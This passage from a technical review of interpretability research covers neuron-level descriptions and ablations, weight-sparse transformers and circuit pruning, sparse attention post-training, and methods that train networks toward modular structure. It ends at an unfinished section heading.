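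A 2.9% rise in loss may still make the model noticeably less capable. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to training with nearly three quarters less compute. The relation between loss and compute will differ in a much larger model, but it is hard to judge from the percentage alone whether the rise is "modest".

To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output. They then clustered these subcircuits into modes, which are sets of occasions on which the neuron has the same computational role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, usually concerns Colorado but has a rare tornado mode. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

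It is better to count a neuron's jobs by mode than by topic, because two texts that look unrelated may use the neuron in the same way. But the number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to fall in the same cluster.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, another model used only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. If a description mentions Colorado, the predicting model can rule out nearly every random passage without knowing which mentions of Colorado activate the neuron.

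In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron's activation token by token from its description. The researchers ablated the neuron, substituted the simulated activations, and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablation this reversed. In the range of strong activations, the simulations recovered 73% of the loss that a perfect simulation would have recovered. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation in that range would recover 0.008, the actual simulations would recover about 0.006.

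New text written with the help of the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description identifies something the neuron responds to, since the text couldn't have been copied from the collection. It doesn't show that the description is complete, because a text about Colorado could activate the neuron strongly even if the description left out tornadoes.

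### What neurons add to the output

Descriptions like these mostly concern when a neuron is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds. In *Part 2*, which tests neurons as safety tools, they call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The vector is fixed, and the text determines how much of it the neuron adds.

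To read an output vector, they used the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the method makes a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and records how the final layer responds. Averaged over many texts and positions, the responses form a matrix Jℓ. For a neuron with output vector w, this gives

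scores = W_U Jℓ w

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final layer's vector into a score for every token. The highest scores indicate which words the neuron tends to promote. An average response can be wrong about a particular text, so Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers.

They used these tools to revisit three common objections to studying neurons. One is that a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to both hacking and the Bible but promotes the name "John" in both cases. It does this in prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its activations are negative in both because its gate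 opens only when its second reading is negative. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This addresses another objection, that the same direction might mean different things in different layers. If it did, knowing that one neuron writes "John" would not tell a researcher what a neuron ten layers later reads.

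The remaining objection, that models spread facts over many neurons, seems to be true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore interpret the parts that recall a fact, though there may be no small part whose removal would make the model forget it.

### Larger models need more neurons

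The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and looked for the smallest share of neurons that a model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

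| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons because the two tests have different requirements. Arora and colleagues only required the model to keep preferring "have" to "has", and they held the other neurons at their averages. The larger study required the circuit to predict ordinary text almost as well as the full model, with all other neurons set to zero. A circuit of 200 neurons can therefore explain one choice between two verbs, even though explaining the whole prediction for a single token would require hundreds of thousands.

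The study also recalculates the original figure of 7.8%, because Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not count its neurons. If those neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and the model then needs about 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. Its activations are still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

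Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, so they have fewer unrelated tokens to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The same might not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

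### What counts as strong and what counts as one job

Descriptions of neurons become less precise as activations get weaker. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic, which also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. These are related to the ship, but including them makes the neuron look less specialised. Cammarata found, in some small samples, that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations.

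Tigges and colleagues concentrate on activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These ranges cover 6% of activations, whereas their ablation experiment kept 7.8%. If both figures refer to the same mix of text, at least 23% of the activations that the model kept fall outside the range where the descriptions work best. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that the model can do without these activations, and the descriptions work less well for them.

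There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether a neuron does one job. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable in different contexts, and they allow for concepts that a model uses but people have no word for. They call a neuron polysemantic when its concepts appear unrelated to people. Under this definition, a neuron would no longer count as polysemantic if people found a connection between its concepts that they had missed, even though the neuron itself had not changed.

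Tigges and colleagues accept that the count depends on such choices. So does Cammarata, who advises against relying heavily on a single score. That is sensible, but the 90% figure is still hard to refute, because a reader who counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job will get a higher figure than one who doesn't, and neither is making a mistake. Prediction tests, such as simulating a neuron from its description, avoid much of this problem because a vague description should predict poorly.

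The choice of test texts is just as important. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from, and lists harder cases: patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They argue that an explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than reading the prompt would.

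An ablation experiment could show a small average effect on ordinary text even if the removed activations were essential for some unusual behaviour. Suppose removing the weak activations destroys an ability that the model uses on one token in 10,000, raising the loss on each such token by 5 nats. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats.

### Whether readable neurons make modular circuits

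A circuit made of neurons might not be modular, even if every neuron had one clear job. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on a typical token, which gives about 41 billion pairs that might interact. Labelling each neuron doesn't reduce that number, but modules would, because a researcher could then study most interactions inside one group at a time.

The connections that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama are not especially sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons for subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb, an average of at least 100 outgoing edges per neuron. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to group them.

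There is better evidence for reuse, which is one half of functional modularity. The neuron for naming a capital affected most of the 50 questions, and the "John" neuron supplies the same name in two unrelated circuits, one for password crackers and one for the Gospels. A measure of overlap would count this sharing against modularity, even though the neuron does the same thing in both circuits, as a shared component in a well-designed machine would.

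The neuron with a Colorado mode and a tornado mode may be a different case. If its activation is 5 in both modes, it adds the same vector both times, and later layers have to use other neurons to tell the two apart. Ablating the neuron would affect both behaviours. A researcher can describe each mode clearly, but no single part of the model corresponds to the tornado mode alone. The clustering method, not the model's wiring, separates the modes by grouping the occasions on which the neuron is active.

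Circuits for different tasks can also share neurons whose descriptions seem irrelevant. In a 500-part circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that is positive on plural nouns in several languages, as one would expect. The description of another neuron near the top of the ranking mentions chemical production processes for its positive pole and French words such as "pourrait" and "va" for its negative pole. Either the description is poor, or this neuron contributes both to agreement and to something quite different.

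*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) finds extensive sharing of this kind. It divides what neurons respond to into archetypes (abstract ideas that recur in many settings), topics and languages. In a middle layer of the model, few neurons belonged mainly to one of these, and most contributed to patterns for all three. The set of active neurons distinguished an archetype from a topic. For example, suppose an archetype activates neurons 1 and 2, a topic activates 2 and 3, and a language activates 1 and 3. The pair of active neurons identifies the concept, but each neuron responds to two concepts, so removing it damages both.

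Such sharing can help the model. Some archetypes usually occur with particular topics, so a neuron that responds to both helps predict the topic when a text mentions only the archetype. This fits Cammarata's view that related things share neurons for a reason. But the circuits still aren't separable, so changing how the model handles the archetype would also affect how it handles the topic.

The neurons that matter for a task also vary a great deal from one example to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, neuron circuits for a whole task covered only a small fraction of the neurons that mattered on a single example. If most of the relevant neurons change with the wording or the subject matter, a researcher who has explained one prompt may have to explain many new neurons for the next.

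The ablation results also don't show whether the neurons' contributions are independent. The 2.9% rise came from removing all the weak activations together, and their contributions may partly cancel. If so, removing only some of them could do more harm than removing them all, in which case explanations of different prompts might not combine into a wider one.

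## Training models with most weights set to zero

A neuron in an ordinary model can be interpretable and still take part in many circuits, partly because it connects to thousands of other parts. Some researchers therefore train models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Any sparse structure is then in the model itself, and finding it doesn't require a second network or a new way of dividing the weights. But the method used to pick out a circuit in such a model can still give misleading results.

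### Keeping only the largest weights

At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained the best-known weight-sparse models. The models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written. After every training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix had the weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.05 and the procedure kept two, it would keep 0.5 and −0.3. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it large enough to be among those kept.

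Training starts with every weight in use and reduces the number of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of the run. By the end, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Activations are mildly sparse too, because the model keeps only the largest quarter of them in most parts of the network.

A table that scores every possible next token based only on the current token stays dense. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to memorise which tokens commonly follow each other.

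Gao and colleagues expected sparse weights to discourage overlap. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few channels, which are single entries of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections that the model needs for something else.

### Pruning down to a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model has to follow the variable's name with ".add" or "+=". In another, the model has to put "in" after the variable of a "for" loop and a colon after the condition of a "while" loop.

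For each task, they learn a mask over the model's nodes. A node stays on if its mask value is positive, and otherwise it takes its average value over the training text, on every prompt and at every position. The mask values are trained to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each node costs. Switching a node on or off is a sudden step, which gives no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. It then looks for the number of nodes that gives a task loss of exactly 0.15.

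Before measuring that loss, the method also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores. Suppose a circuit scores the right token 1 point above the wrong one, which gives a loss of 0.31. Doubling the scores widens the gap to 2 points and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit passes. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. Part of this difference comes from counting edges rather than nodes. Ten neurons connected to ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only 20 in a sparse one, even though the number of nodes is the same.

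### The quote circuit in full

The circuit for closing a string begins with two tokens, `("` and `('`. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the model first represents each kind of quote in its own channel. Two neurons in the first MLP layer then read these channels.

Gao and colleagues call the neurons a quote detector and a quote-type classifier, but these names fit the two channels that the neurons write to. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes one neuron as responding to double quotes and the other to single quotes. If D and S are their activations, and we simplify the weights to 1 and −1, the channels contain

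detector = D + S

type = D − S

A double quote gives D = 1 and S = 0, so the detector is 1 and the type is +1. A single quote gives D = 0 and S = 1, so the detector is also 1 but the type is −1. For any other token, the detector and the type are both 0.

The attention head reads these two channels and writes its result to one more, which favours one closing quote or the other. This wiring would account for all 12 nodes: six for the MLP (two channels it reads, two neurons and two channels it writes) and six for the head (two channels it reads, a query, a key, a value and one channel it writes). The nine edges are one into each neuron, two out of each neuron, one into the key, one into the value and one out of the value. The query needs no edge because it is constant.

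The circuit accounts for the model's answers on the task better than for the output channel's values in ordinary code. The channel is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. But in the circuit as described, the head would keep attending to the opening quote after the string had ended. Something else in the model probably brings the channel back to near zero, and this wouldn't show up in the task because every prompt stops just before the closing quote.

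### A failure predicted from the circuit

Gao and colleagues also studied how a model predicts whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. Every opening bracket activates a value channel in an attention head. The head's query is almost zero, so the head attends equally to all tokens and averages that channel over them. If an opening bracket has a value of 10 and every other token has 0, the average over ten tokens is 1 with one opening bracket and 2 with two. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.

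A second head uses the depth to detect whether the list is nested. It has an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention when no position has a high score. If the sink's score is 6 and the only other position's score is four times the depth, that position gets 12% of the attention at a depth of 1 and 88% at a depth of 2. The head therefore outputs strongly only for nested lists, where it makes the model more likely to predict the double bracket.

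Averaging is a poor way to count, and the researchers used this to predict two mistakes. First, an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average to 2 and make the model close two lists instead of one, which it did. Second, a long nested list should lower the average and make the model close one list instead of two, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.5. The full model, with nothing pruned, did start to close long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors closely followed the strength of the depth signal.

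This is better evidence than an ablation on the task's own prompts, because pruning didn't use these inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They might count brackets in the same way, but weak models could fail on long lists for other reasons.

The simplified circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the researchers left out of the diagram have another 1,217. One omitted attention layer repeats the depth signal. Replacing its contribution with a rescaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.004. The layer is therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

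Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The third tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find the type. They could only partly explain this circuit, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace it or the bracket circuit without knowing the task in advance.

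### The cost of sparse weights

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, since the nonzero weights can be placed on more possible connections. Longer training improves predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

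Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Nvidia's H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Training is even harder to speed up, because the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two dense matrices even if most of the weights are zero. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

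### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models will probably stay small, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that maps them back.

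Each bridge has to predict one model's activations from the other's. The researchers also run hybrids that switch from one model to the other at some layer, and they penalise the KL divergence between each hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. A four-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each one, but training includes only the hybrids that switch once.

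To test the bridges, the researchers found the quote circuit in a sparse four-layer model and changed its quote-type channel from the value for a double quote to the value for a single quote. They then used the bridges to translate this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

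These results show that the dense model represents the type of quote in a direction that the bridge can find, but not that the model computes or uses this information with the same circuit. Changing the representation would have this effect however the model had produced it. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary.

### Pruned circuits that work differently from the model

In 2026 another researcher replicated the main result and then tested whether the pruned circuits were faithful. The replication used models trained on simple English stories and compared their circuits on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits,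 and the difference was smaller.

The circuits looked readable, but pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsense task. The researcher pruned for a circuit that would predict "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the required word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar result, so pruning does find real behaviour more easily. But because it can also build a small circuit for a rule the model never learned, finding a circuit doesn't prove that it was there before the search. Earlier work had also found masks that made networks with random weights do well on image tasks.

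One circuit for the pronoun task left out an essential step, in which an attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. For example, if a prompt has eight tokens and the value is 8 on the name and 0 elsewhere, attending only to the name would give 8, while averaging over all the tokens gives 1.

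The weaker signal can be enough because the model rescales the residual stream before predicting a token. Pruning removes most of what the stream normally contains, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Pruning also changed the function of some nodes. One separated questions from other sentences in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. Another had positive activations for male names before pruning and negative activations for female names afterwards. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the circuit would therefore not describe how they behave in the full model.

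The clearest failure involved prompts unlike those used for pruning. In the simplified object task, "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". The prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% of prompts with matching ones, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

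The replication's author concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that weight-sparse training should be abandoned. Some of the problem may also come from a change in the replication, which set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits. The author later suggested that using averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

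A researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed pruning with random or adversarial masks, like those in VPD. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits than dense ones under this test. The old pruning method may have made circuits in both kinds of model too small, so the factor of 16 could rise or fall. The bracket circuit is better supported than that average because it predicted mistakes in the full model.

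### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) examines when individual weights matter. This is another way, besides circuit search, to check whether sparse training makes a model's parts more specialised. The paper covers Gao and colleagues' Python model, the replication's sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model.

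The method sets one MLP weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these passages and writes up to 100 short computer functions, each of which tries to identify where the weight matters. One function might return "true" on the words "import" and "from", for example. To score a function f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where f is true:

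recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. Repeating the calculation with the weight restored only where f is false gives a value called the inverse. The function's score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3000 to 2.3010. Restoring it only on tokens where f is true lowers the loss to 2.3001, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.3008, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the required 0.75. The function must also be true on at most half of all tokens, because otherwise a description such as "any token" would pass the recovery test.

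The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that pass. In the strictest test, a weight has to score reliably well on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
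| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description. In the strictest test, the figures are lower, at 9.6% and 15.0%. The percentages change by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, so no single figure is very meaningful. But the order of the four models stays the same, and the gap between sparse and dense models is largest in the strictest test. The method doesn't use pruning, so the problems with pruned circuits don't affect this result.

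The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and most are simple lists of tokens. Describing some weights requires more context than the current token. For one weight in the quote circuit, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because the same token can open or close a string. Including context from up to eight tokens back raised the score to 0.83.

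Single weights can also show functions that are not apparent from a neuron's overall activation. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered", but a label for its activation would miss most of what its input weights do. Some respond to those verbs, others suppress the neuron on verbs such as "thought", and others respond to punctuation.

### Making a trained model sparser

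It would be much cheaper to make an existing model sparse than to train a sparse one from the beginning. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. In an ordinary head, softmax gives every earlier position at least a little weight. Their version adds a gate for each pair of positions:

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V

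where A contains only zeros and ones, d is the length of a key, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The higher the score for a pair, the more likely its gate is to open. Further training minimises the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a chosen limit.

GPT-2 Small kept 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. GPT-2 processed 64 tokens at a time, so each head had fewer than ten links for the whole passage. The target losses were slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo.

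Circuits for individual tasks also became smaller. They needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The figures for heads are more informative, because a model that has lost over 99% of its links can hardly have circuits with many of them. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, the number of heads needed fell from 61 to 9, and most of those 9 had a recognisable copying pattern.

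Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. In a prompt about opposites, more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2 carried most of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse version. But the MLPs and the other weights remain dense. The further training may also have changed how the model does the task, so a circuit found in the sparse version may not explain the original.

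*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) used further training to shrink the circuit for one chosen behaviour. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges between heads and MLPs, then trains a small addition to the weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's predictions. It undoes any step that lowers task accuracy or general language ability too far. Across four tasks and eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without training gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

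Some of these circuits were small enough to test exhaustively. Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges from the circuits of 48 runs and compared each pair's effect with the sum of the effects of removing each edge alone. Every circuit, even those with only three edges, contained at least one pair whose effects did not add up. Such interactions are compatible with modularity, since parts of one module should work together, but they mean that nobody can explain the circuit one edge at a time. The training may also discard some of the original mechanism. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 lost three of the eight known backup heads.

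Yan and colleagues compared their retrained factorisation of GPT-2 Small with a model trained from scratch to be sparse. With 26.8 million nonzero weights each, the two models had almost the same loss, 3.44 and 3.45. Factoring and retraining used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting the text GPT-2 had already learned from. On two of four tasks, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit did almost no harm or even helped, so the circuit wasn't necessary for those tasks. The comparison tested weight-sparse training only at mild sparsity, with about 68% of the weights set to zero, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

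### A sparse model for testing other methods

In October 2026 Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made activations sparse instead of weights. Their main model has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest of 8,192 activations and sets the others to zero. The model therefore has very sparse use by design, but each neuron's connections to the residual stream remain dense.

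A language model described 100 of the sparse model's neurons and then used each description to predict which passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction loss. Greater width explains little of the difference, since the figure was 66.7% for a dense model with equally wide layers. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss.

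Korznikov and colleagues also searched for circuits behind single predictions. A median of 12 neurons preserved at least 95% of the right word's probability when all other neurons were set to zero. On some prompts, removing the circuit had less effect. Three neurons were sufficient to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but they were not necessary. Removing them left about 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons must support the same prediction.

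The model is most useful for testing methods whose results are otherwise hard to check. Each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, which are what an SAE or a transcoder is meant to recover. The researchers trained one of each on the middle layer, with the correct number of features and the correct number active. They matched every true output vector with the most similar learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE.

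This supports the case for transcoders over SAEs, although the transcoder has an advantage here because it has the same form as the layer it imitates. It still did better when the researchers changed how many features could be active, so the exact match isn't essential. But a similarity of 0.71 is well short of 1, even though the conditions were more favourable than in any real model. This transcoder imitated the layer with an error of only about 1%, which shows that a transcoder can be almost perfectly accurate and still divide the work differently from the layer.

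Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined signals about body parts, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time. Compressing a sparse layer into fewer neurons can therefore produce polysemantic neurons. The experiment can't show whether ordinary models become polysemantic this way, because the dense layer, unlike an ordinary model, was trained to copy a sparse one.

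## Training pressures that separate functions

Setting weights or activations to zero limits what a model can use, but doesn't directly reward keeping different functions separate. Good performance doesn't require that separation either. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) looked for the best small networks at every combination of modularity and wiring cost on one visual task. They found networks that performed the task perfectly throughout the range, including many that were not modular. Something besides performance would have to favour the modular ones, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

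### Goals that change but share their parts

Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modules arise when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. They tested this by evolving simulated networks without gradients. In each generation, they made more copies of the better networks and changed the copies at random.

One task from this line of work uses eight pixels, divided into a left and a right half. Certain patterns in each half count as objects. During training, the goal switches back and forth between detecting whether both halves contain an object and detecting whether either does. Suppose a network has a unit L that is 1 when there is an object on the left and 0 otherwise, and a similar unit R for the right. It can compute "both" by checking whether L + R is above 1.5 and "either" by checking whether it is above 0.5, so switching goals only requires changing one threshold. A network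 without such units might have to change many weights, so repeated switching favours networks that have them.

Kashtan and Alon describe this as moving the population to a region where good solutions for all the goals lie close together. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later built a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). The model helps explain why changing goals can also make evolution much faster.

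*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates and that it can fail in other types of network. It is also unclear how to design training problems with this structure. These experiments used small evolved networks, not language models. Ordinary language model training mixes many subjects together throughout, so it probably contains little of this kind of goal change.

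### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler cause, which works even when the goal never changes. They evolved networks on the eight-pixel task, where the goal was always to detect whether both halves contained an object. In half of the runs, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This cost affected selection only a quarter of the time.

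After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network into two groups put the left and right inputs in different groups in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. The median network answered every case correctly with the cost and 98% of cases without it. When the question changed from "both" to "either", networks evolved with the cost adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it.

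Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, which gives some reason to expect modules from weight-sparse training too. But the connection cost also raised Q, though by less than on the divided task, on a problem with no separate parts, where a network must detect whether any four pixels are on. A connection cost can therefore produce structural modularity that doesn't reflect the task.

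Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the idea to networks trained with gradients, in a method called brain-inspired modular training. They give each neuron a position in space and minimise

loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d |w|

where w is a weight, d is the distance between the neurons it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They penalise biases as well. A weight of 0.5 between neurons 0.2 apart adds 0.1 to the sum, while the same weight between neurons 1.1 apart adds 0.55. Gradient descent can leave a neuron stuck far from the ones it works with, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer when that lowers the cost. Each neuron keeps its weights, so a swap doesn't change what the network computes.

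When a network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, it split into two unconnected halves. On handwritten digits, the penalty lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 98.0%. It hurt performance more on some regression tasks. On one formula, the error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, although it was still small.

Modules that are easy to see in a diagram may not be separable. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but each module probably supplies only part of the evidence. If each could usually find the answer alone, accuracy should have stayed high with the remaining two.

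Their largest transformer had two layers with one attention head each and solved a simple regression problem. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, but its networks are also far from language models.

### Rewarding clusters directly

A more direct approach is to penalise a network for strong connections between clusters, using a measure such as the normalised cut. Filan and colleagues did this with small MLPs, and also tried starting training from clustered weights. Both methods produced more clustered networks with little loss of accuracy.

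Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) found in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* that ordinary trained models were very hard to divide into clusters. When they penalized interactions between clusters while training an image classifier on ten kinds of object, the clusters contained smaller, separate circuits for the different labels.

The training method in a follow-up paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), also produced smaller circuits. But its clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks, according to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The toy networks suggest a reason, since a penalty on the connections between hidden units would treat the separate and mixed networks equally, although only the separate one kept its tasks apart.

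### Choosing which text trains which part

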